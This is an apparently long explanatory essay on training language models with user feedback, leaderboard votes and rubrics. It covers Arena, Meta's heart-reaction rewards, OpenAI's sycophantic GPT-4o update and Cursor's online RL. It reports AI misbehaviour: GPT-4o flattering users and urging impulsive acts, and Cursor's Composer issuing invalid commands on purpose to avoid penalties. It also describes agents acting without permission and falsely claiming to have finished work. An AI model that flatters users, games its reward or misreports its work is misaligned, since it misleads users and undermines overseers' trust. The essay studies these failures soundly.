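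Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so it can attribute a difference in average results to the model rather than to the kind of person who would have chosen it. It calculates each signal separately, then averages them into one headline figure called "net improvement". In mid-August, a ranking based on 1.8 million sessions showed Claude Opus 5 with a net improvement of 12.19% over the average model (Arena, 2026).

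This is scalarisation with equal weights. A model that gained 10 points on tool hallucination and lost 10 on confirmed success would keep the same headline figure, although most users would probably care more about confirmed success. Arena also reduces the feedback before averaging it. A user may explain in detail what the agent did wrong, but for this signal Arena counts the message only as a complaint.

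Keeping the signals separate has already helped Arena find faults in them that would have been much harder to trace from the average alone. The first version of steerability looked only at what happened after a user's correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got everything right got no credit. Bash recovery had a similar flaw because it ignored sessions in which no command failed. Arena redefined both signals in autumn 2026, and many models changed places in the new bash ranking.

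The Alignment Index, launched on October 8, 2026, measures bad behaviour in the same kind of session. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and looked for three failures: taking actions without permission, such as deleting files; attributing statements or facts to the wrong source; and claiming to have finished work that the agent hadn't done, such as checks that never took place. An ordinary vote could easily miss the last kind, because the voter may believe the agent's report.

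The order of the models also changed. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), several OpenAI models were near the top of the first Alignment Index, while Claude Fable came ninth. A month earlier, two versions of Claude Fable had been among the top three in the overall text ranking.

### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

In September 2025, Arena launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives labs and other companies detailed analyses of how users respond to their models. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported in June that the company had reached $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after the launch. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January.

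Sacra, an investment research firm, says Arena charges customers by the number of contests, votes and prompts they use. Arena therefore earns more when a lab tests more variants, which gives it a financial reason to resist the kind of limit on private testing that Singh and colleagues proposed. That doesn't mean it favours paying customers in the public ranking.

The revenue is also the best sign that labs and other companies want more than a rank, since they could read the public ranking for free. They pay for a more detailed account of where their models win and lose, which they can use during development and don't have to publish.

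### Does the headline number still matter?

The overall text score has probably lost some influence. The leading models are too close for it to distinguish them well, and much commercial work has moved to agents, which Arena ranks separately. Buyers can also now see that the highest-ranked model may not be the best choice. On November 22, 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of the next model. Claude's median task cost $33.11 and took about an hour. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,291, but its median task cost $2.17 and took 17 minutes.

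The same page still puts a single combined index at the top, although Arena also lists task completion, praise and complaint, steerability and bash reliability separately. On task completion, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.2, by 1,346 to 1,338. Fable's large lead on the index must therefore come mainly from the other signals, but a reader who looks only at the index won't see this.

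More rankings also give companies more results to choose from. A lab that is fifth overall may be first for web pages, video or low cost, and can advertise that place instead. This resembles the problem of the 27 variants, except that the company is choosing among one model's scores rather than among models. Publishing all the rankings side by side makes such claims easy to check, but Arena can't make a company quote the unflattering ones.

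The newer signals would matter most for training if labs used them as separate rewards or refused to release a model that did badly on one of them. Arena's rankings and revenue don't show whether any lab does this. A lab that required a minimum score on the Alignment Index before launch would be keeping two measurements separate at point 5, while a lab that looked only at the combined agent index would again be relying on a single number, though one based on much more than a vote between two answers.

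## User reactions as rewards at Meta and OpenAI

Arena has to attract people to its site to collect their votes, but a company with a popular chatbot can collect reactions from its own users, some of whom tap a heart or a thumb on an answer. In 2025 Meta described an experiment that trained models to earn hearts. The same year, OpenAI added users' thumb ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, in an update that it withdrew within days.

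### Why Meta chose the heart

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not want what its users want. They therefore trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart.

Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, but the chatbot had enough traffic for the researchers to assemble a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. They also considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the tone of the user's next message, and whether the user kept chatting or came back the next day. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check that link, they looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose rate of giving hearts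 on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in the rate of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in the rate of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

This is weak evidence that hearts bring people back. People who already like chatbots may be more likely both to tap hearts and to stay. Only one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a change of 10 percentage points would be enormous. Meta's training later raised the share of messages that got a heart by at most 0.028 percentage points, which by the same formula would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

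The reward model reads up to ten turns of conversation and one answer, then estimates the probability p of a heart. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, its loss doesn't need a second answer:

loss = −ln p, if the answer got a heart

loss = −ln (1 − p), if it didn't

If the predicted chance of a heart is 5%, the loss is 3.00 for an answer that gets a heart and 0.05 for one that doesn't. Every answer without a heart is a negative example, including excellent answers to people who never tap a reaction.

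Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from single answers. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one random answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A model trained on these answers was only 3% less accurate at picking winners than one trained on full pairs. But an annotator had judged every answer in that dataset, whereas most of Meta's users had expressed no opinion.

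Even so, the reward model scored a random answer with a heart above a random one without a heart 85% of the time. It had mostly learned about tone, and the answers it scored highest were warm and empathetic, many of them farewells. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a refusal a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to correct this.

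### Predicting an A/B test in advance

The heart model was also useful for comparing finished chatbots. The researchers had ten versions of Meta's chat model answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the heart model's predictions for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version had produced in an A/B test.

A company would want such a number when it decides what to release because an A/B test takes time and exposes real users to a model that may be worse. Developers can score 10,000 answers before anyone outside the company sees the model. The prompts stay the same, so developers can compare a new version with any earlier one. Han and colleagues write that Meta could block any model that would reduce hearts simply by checking its score.

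With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high. A more serious limitation is that Meta hadn't trained any of the ten directly to earn hearts. The score predicted users' reactions when the models differed for other reasons, but training on the score can teach a model to raise it in ways the earlier versions didn't. The researchers recommend using the score only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety, because it mainly measures a positive tone. They also caution that a long-term outcome such as retention is much harder to predict from a model's answers.

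### What training on hearts changed

For the main experiment, Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on hearts. The helpfulness reward, weighted 0.7, came from annotators' comparisons much like those Meta had collected for Llama 3. The safety reward, weighted 0.3, came from comparisons of answers to harmful requests.

Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

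| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

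On the Bradley–Terry scale used for the helpfulness scores, the 0.25-point gap between the baseline and the aggressive version means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to the moderate version's answer about 52% of the time. Helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7 but still fell, because adding a third reward reduced its share of the total weight, from 70% to 54% in the aggressive version.

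The heart-trained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end conversations. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version kept wishing them well and saying "Bye!"

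The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% gain. "Bye" appeared in about 2% more of the aggressive version's responses, and if each of those was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would raise the rate of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone. It is harder to judge whether that tone is an improvement or another form of reward hacking, since many people want a friendly chatbot.

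Meta had picked hearts partly because they correlated with retention, but training on them produced a model that ended conversations early. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. In their experiment, each reward applied to a separate set of prompts, so no reward directly penalized an unhelpful farewell on a prompt from the heart set. The proposed rule resembles Llama 2's switch more than a weighted sum, because a heart could not make up for an unhelpful answer. Han and colleagues favoured the moderate version of the three, but they don't say whether Meta kept it in the product.

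### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had far more trouble with users' reactions. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
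| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday, April 27 | Decided that the model was misbehaving and, late that night, changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | Published its detailed account |

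The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

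GPT-4o became sycophantic even though OpenAI trained it with several rewards, including ones for whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. When these rewards conflicted during training, their relative weights determined which behaviour the model learned.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but such changes can still favour flattery when combined. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.30 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.12. The frank answer still leads by 0.18 after any one change and by 0.06 after any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and training begins to favour it.

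OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published neither the reward weights nor what the primary reward measured. The reward may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as writing that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". It's also unclear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as part of how the company usually teaches its models, and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

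Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from single answers, much as Meta did with heart reactions. Lambert suspects that this model was too easy to exploit, since reinforcement learning tends to raise whichever reward is easiest to raise. Users usually click thumbs-down out of frustration, but it is less obvious who regularly clicks thumbs-up, and why.

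The same essay cites John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, who suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot to assess their business plan has a stake in hearing that it is good. A paid annotator has no such stake but knows less about what the person needed.

### Why the A/B test won

OpenAI could still have stopped the update before launch. Its staff had run automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, checked it for safety, and run an A/B test with a small number of users. Experienced model designers had also talked to it at length. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

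OpenAI decided to launch because of positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before launch measured it. The testers hadn't been told to look for it, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training, because one of the things OpenAI measures in such tests is thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which it had just added to the training. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up by flattering people would do well on that measure. Meta's test had the same weakness, since Meta trained on hearts and then counted them in the test, but its researchers also compared helpfulness and safety scores and read the conversations.

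A good A/B result is hard to argue with in a launch meeting because it scores the new and old versions on the same scale, with a margin of error. The testers had no score for how "off" the previous version had felt, and no agreed point at which oddness would justify cancelling a launch. Lambert makes a similar point about researchers and engineers. They spend their careers improving measurable results, so they tend to trust measurements over gut feelings, and when they have many good measurements, they can easily believe they have covered everything.

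The same problem can arise when the objection contains numbers. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The researchers considered nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

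The colleagues had a point, because unhappiness may lead people to use ChatGPT more. But the finding also raised a doubt about OpenAI's A/B tests, which measure usage patterns. If heavy use sometimes accompanies harm, an increase in use isn't clearly good, and it would be odd to require stronger evidence of harm than of benefit.

A company can push a model towards retaining users without ever training it on their behaviour. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* describes a hypothetical company that constantly tests new model versions and system prompts, and keeps a change only if retention doesn't fall. Over many rounds, this selects for whatever retains people, just as picking the best of 27 variants selected for what Arena's voters preferred. The essay raises the possibility that OpenAI's purchase of Statsig, which makes software for such tests, is a step in this direction.

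Lambert talked to leading people in this work at several labs and reports that they were not thinking about increasing retention at all. He attributes the GPT-4o episode to error rather than intent. But his account dates from May 2025, and the people who train a model's behaviour may not be the ones who decide whether to launch it.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has disclosed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to give more weight to spot checks, add an optional early testing phase and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, it had promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as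 a reward.

OpenAI did add tests for sycophancy. According to passages of the GPT-5 system card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 on a new sycophancy test in August 2025, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy directly in live traffic, instead of inferring from users' approval that nothing was wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* added tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for conversations about mental health.

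OpenAI also announces smaller changes than it used to. Its *Model Release Notes* list, for example, a January 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt that made the model's default personality more conversational. TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity* (2026) reports that in March OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing".

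There is less evidence about long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about clicks or time spent, and that it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Returning is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, but people can return to a chatbot because it is useful or because they have become attached to it.

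OpenAI also kept using user signals after the rollback. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that decides which model should answer a request, and says OpenAI continuously trains it on signals such as when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. This seems a safer use of people's choices than rewarding the wording of answers, since the router doesn't write the answers, though it could still learn to pick the more flattering model.

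In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over competition from Google. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that his memo told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach. One person who had worked on GPT-4o said it had given daily use a "'wow' bump". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, reports that the memo also called for OpenAI to top rankings like Arena's. So seven months after the rollback, popularity with users and a high place in the rankings were both still explicit goals, and the reported gain in daily use helps explain why.

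OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) provides the clearest evidence about launch decisions. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI tested it in simulated conversations where a difficult user talks about self-harm, mental health or emotional dependence. The model did significantly worse on self-harm than the one it was replacing. OpenAI launched it anyway, noting that undesirable responses had not increased in online experiments. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

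As in April 2025, a good result with real users outweighed a warning, but this time the online experiments measured harmful responses directly rather than signs that users were pleased. The simulated conversations are also deliberately extreme, so a model can do worse on them without doing noticeably worse in ordinary use. But serious cases are rare, and an online experiment may include too few of them to reveal a difference.

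The August 2026 system card includes no score for sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but outsiders can't tell from the card whether sycophancy has improved since GPT-5, or whether a bad result would have blocked the launch. Legal action may reveal more. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

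### The case for user signals

Feedback from users is still useful. Users know what they were trying to do, while annotators judge conversations they had no part in and follow guidelines that may reflect what a company thinks people want. Thumbs and hearts also cost almost nothing to collect, and they cover the requests people actually make.

Users were also part of the reason OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update so quickly. The company monitored usage and feedback over the weekend after the launch, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Its A/B test had reached only a small number of people and measured their behavior more than their opinions. Developers can learn much more from a complaint that ChatGPT has praised a terrible idea than from a thumbs-down.

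User feedback can help test a model without serving as a reward. OpenAI keeps a set of conversations in which users flagged a factual error, and tests new models on them. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on this set than GPT-5.5 Instant. The user's flag only identifies a difficult conversation. A separate grading model with web access checks the facts, so pleasing the user who complained doesn't improve the new model's results.

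The thumbs ratings did reflect what users liked. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimates at about 100,000 people. Many protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Some people have a lasting preference for a warm and agreeable chatbot. OpenAI's mistake was to give that preference too much weight in a default model, which people also rely on for advice about their health, money and relationships.

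### Accepted and rejected code

Programming tools get a clearer reaction from their users. Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer either presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day, and every suggestion it shows gets one of these two reactions, whereas Meta's users left 99.9% of messages without a heart.

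In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company's researchers give an unusually concrete example of the reward:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The user rejects it | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If the user will accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

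The model therefore gains from showing a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 60% chance has an expected reward of 0.35, while one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model does better to show nothing. To set the threshold at 40% instead, Cursor could use rewards of 0.60 and −0.40. By choosing these rewards, Cursor specifies how much annoyance a useful suggestion is worth, a trade-off that a thumbs-up leaves unstated.

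The actual reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code to suggest more changes, but the method still gives each action one number.

Cursor wanted its suggestion model to learn when to show nothing, since the model could already interpret the code. It could have trained a separate model to hide bad suggestions instead. Jackson and colleagues describe how GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, used a small formula for this in 2022. The formula had 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

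The training method works only with reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release updates constantly. Releasing a version and collecting enough data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model, which became the default, made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the reduction came from suggestions they would have rejected. For example, if users had accepted 25% of the old model's suggestions, they would have rejected 750 out of 1,000. The new model would have made 790 suggestions instead, and users would have rejected about 537.

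Acceptance is a better sign of quality in code than a heart reaction is in conversation, because the programmer has a task to finish and will often find out whether the code works. But it is still a quick judgement, and a programmer can accept a suggestion that contains a subtle bug or that they then half rewrite.

Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, an agent for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. It is harder to charm users into keeping an edit than into giving a thumbs-up, and tracking which edits stay also catches some of the suggestions that people accept too quickly.

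Composer still found ways to cheat. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid being penalized. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as negative examples.

At another point Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Its reward happened to favour asking too many questions, just as the reward for Meta's heart-trained models had happened to favour asking fewer. Cursor noticed because it also tracked how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward before that rate collapsed.

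Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users than in simulated tasks, because people trying to get work done notice when the agent isn't helping. That is plausible for code, where a failure soon gets in the way, but much less true of flattery, which the user may enjoy. Cursor also runs a set of standard tests on each new version before releasing it, so a higher reward alone isn't enough for a release.

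## Rules and rubrics as rewards

Cursor could write its reward as three numbers because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't, but no single click shows whether a chatbot's answer about a drug dose is good. Some labs have therefore listed what a good answer should contain or avoid, and had a language model check answers against each item separately. OpenAI has used rewards of this kind in several released models, which makes them the strongest candidate for a format richer than a single score that has lasted.

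### From Sparrow to OpenAI's safety rules

DeepMind tried the idea in 2022 with Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the 23 rules DeepMind wrote, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. In one task, annotators chose the best of several answers. In another, they got one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether they succeeded. One kind of reward model learned to predict the annotators' preferences, and another learned to estimate the probability that a conversation had broken a given rule.

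During reinforcement learning, DeepMind averaged the rule scores, put the average and the preference score on a common scale, and added them. To pick the best of several finished answers, it instead multiplied the preference score by the geometric mean of the rule scores, which falls more than an ordinary average when an answer is likely to break a single rule. If an answer is certain to follow 22 rules but has only a 1% chance of following the last one, the ordinary average is 0.96 and the geometric mean is 0.82.

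People who set out to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. The separate records also showed that Sparrow was no better than simpler versions at resisting attempts to make it break the rules on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. A single harmlessness score would have hidden these failures. Glaese and colleagues suspect that they had collected too little data on those rules, and they warned that the rule set needed substantial expansion before any real-world use.

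Anthropic replaced people's labels for harm with about ten written principles, which the researchers admitted they had picked in a "fairly ad hoc" way. In *Constitutional AI*, a language model read two answers and chose the better one according to a principle, and Anthropic trained a preference model on those choices. The researchers argued that the principles were more transparent than labels, because nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and summarize their overall effect. But the preference model still reduced each answer to one score at point 3, the reward model's output, and that score didn't show which principle the answer had violated.

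In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue that turning rules into training data for a reward model can lose part of what the rules specify, so OpenAI left out that step. Human labels had also caused problems. When annotators ranked answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured answers with a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

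The researchers therefore broke OpenAI's safety policy into yes/no propositions, such as "contains a short apology" and "is judgmental". A grader model estimates the probability that each is true of an answer, and the reward is

total reward = helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability)

The sum has about 20 terms, including some for combinations of propositions. The terms depend on whether the model should refuse firmly, refuse with empathy or comply. OpenAI fitted the weights to synthetic answers whose correct ranking followed from the policy. Its researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's instructions, whereas DeepMind had collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations for Sparrow.

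On a measure that combines refusing unsafe requests with answering safe ones, training with the rules scored 97.1 and training on human safety labels scored 91.7. That gap slightly overstates the benefit of the rules. A model trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, so the rules added 1.3 points, while the human labels lowered the score by causing too many refusals.

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company had used the method "since our GPT‑4 launch, including GPT‑4o mini", and planned to keep using it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-4o mini in July 2024, so the method stayed in use through more than a year of releases. This is the clearest public statement by any lab that it kept using separate criteria to train its products. The statement covers only safety, and OpenAI said that rules are harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing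 a good essay. OpenAI's later safety training taught models to reason about its content policies, so the same rules may no longer be in use.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

OpenAI's rules applied to whole classes of requests. The rubrics of 2025 and 2026 usually belong to a single prompt, so they can mention the particular facts that a good answer needs. The typical method has five steps:

1. An expert or a language model writes criteria for the prompt, each of which an answer either meets or doesn't.
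2. The writer marks how important each criterion is, with a number or a label.
3. The policy produces several answers, and a grader model checks every answer against every criterion.
4. Software adds the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total weight, which gives a reward between 0 and 1.
5. The training algorithm compares the rewards of the answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely.

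Experts wrote the criteria for *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, and gave each one a weight from −10 to 10. Other experts then agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were valid. Agreeing with a criterion is easier than thinking of it independently, so this high figure is weak evidence that the rubrics were complete.

*RubricBench* (2026) limits each human-written rubric to between two and ten yes/no checks. The writers must include requirements the user didn't state, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. They draft the criteria without seeing any answers, so that they don't write a rubric to justify an answer they already like. *MetaRubric* (2026) gives a language model a similar instruction and has it label each criterion as nice to have, should have, must have, or a contraindication.

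### The "Rubrics as Rewards" experiments

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the method at Scale AI, the annotation vendor. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. For each prompt, OpenAI models read a reference answer and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and grading them with GPT-4o mini.

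For comparison, they trained the same model on a single score from 1 to 10 for each answer, with no rubric. The best rubric method beat this by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench result is less independent because GPT-4o mini graded both the training and the test, and the test itself uses rubrics. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the answer was concise, did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

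A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the grader had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the answer | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |
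| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone. On 1,000 conversations, the weakest rubric method scored 32.0% and the reference answer 31.7%, a difference too small to support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that the rubric method did significantly better. The gap between the human-written and model-written rubrics is also small enough to be chance.

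Rubrics made small graders more useful. Models trained with graders of different sizes scored between 25.0% and 27.9% when the grader had a rubric, and between 22.0% and 25.4% when it didn't. Small models are probably better at checking one fact at a time than at judging a whole answer.

The best method in the main experiments showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for one mark from 1 to 10. It did slightly better than a weighted sum of separate verdicts, a method the researchers describe as more transparent but brittle. The criteria improve the grader's judgement, but the grader never reports which ones the answer met, so the reduction happens at point 3 rather than at point 4, the combined reward. Weights also mattered less than one might expect, since removing the importance labels in another test raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

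### Two answers with the same total

One of the medical prompts describes a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. Here are four criteria adapted from the rubric, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used for the weighted sum:

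| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation that gives 780 mEq (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains that the patient's acidosis is severe (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Warns against correcting it too fast (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Both answers get a reward of 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. Answer A gives the safe dose without showing the calculation. Answer B shows the calculation but never says how much to give, so the only dose a hurried reader will find in it is five times too high. In a weighted sum, an important detail and an optional one together make up exactly for the missing dose, even though the label "essential" suggests that nothing could.

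Different weights would break this tie and create others. With equal weights, four yes/no criteria allow 16 patterns of verdicts but only five possible totals.

### Released models that used rubrics

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, gave one of the fuller accounts of using rubrics as rewards when it released Kimi K2 in July 2025. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that Moonshot first used public and in-house preference data to train K2 to judge answers. One copy of K2 then answered a wide range of prompts, and another used three rubrics to compare the answers in pairs.

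According to DigitalOcean, the core rubric covers clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity, while prescriptive rules forbid answers that open with praise or justify themselves. *Kimi K2*, a technical summary, adds that people wrote some of the criteria. By these accounts, K2 reads the rubrics and then ranks the answers, so the criteria inform an overall comparison rather than producing verdicts that software adds up.

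Moonshot also used rubrics to select training data. On its Kimi site, the company describes simulated tasks in which K2 had to use software tools. A judge model checked the results against each task's rubric, and Moonshot kept the good ones as training data. This process reduces a detailed rubric result to a decision about whether to keep the example.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists three more families of released models:

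| Model | Use of criteria, according to the survey |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rubrics guide the reinforcement learning data, and a model that writes out its judgements supplies the reward on tasks that are hard to check |
| GLM-5, from Z.ai | Separate criteria for chat and role-play, including creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues |
| Qwen3, from Alibaba | Rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation |

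The survey describes these practices as "only partially documented" and doesn't explain how any of the three companies combined the criteria. DeepSeek's practice seems to have grown out of an earlier one. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company had V3 judge answers to open-ended questions several times and take a vote. Using six votes raised V3's accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%. NVIDIA is a weaker case because it tested its yes/no principles on one of Alibaba's models, and its own 2024 Nemotron chatbot used a single score.

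Several companies have used rubrics to train released models, usually alongside rewards for checkable tasks such as mathematics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites experiments in which combining the two worked better than using either alone. Public accounts of the Chinese models mostly cover one generation each, so only OpenAI's safety rules have a documented history across versions.

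### A second loss inside the training algorithm

Gunjal and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt. It doesn't use the reward directly. It first calculates an advantage:

advantage = (answer's reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

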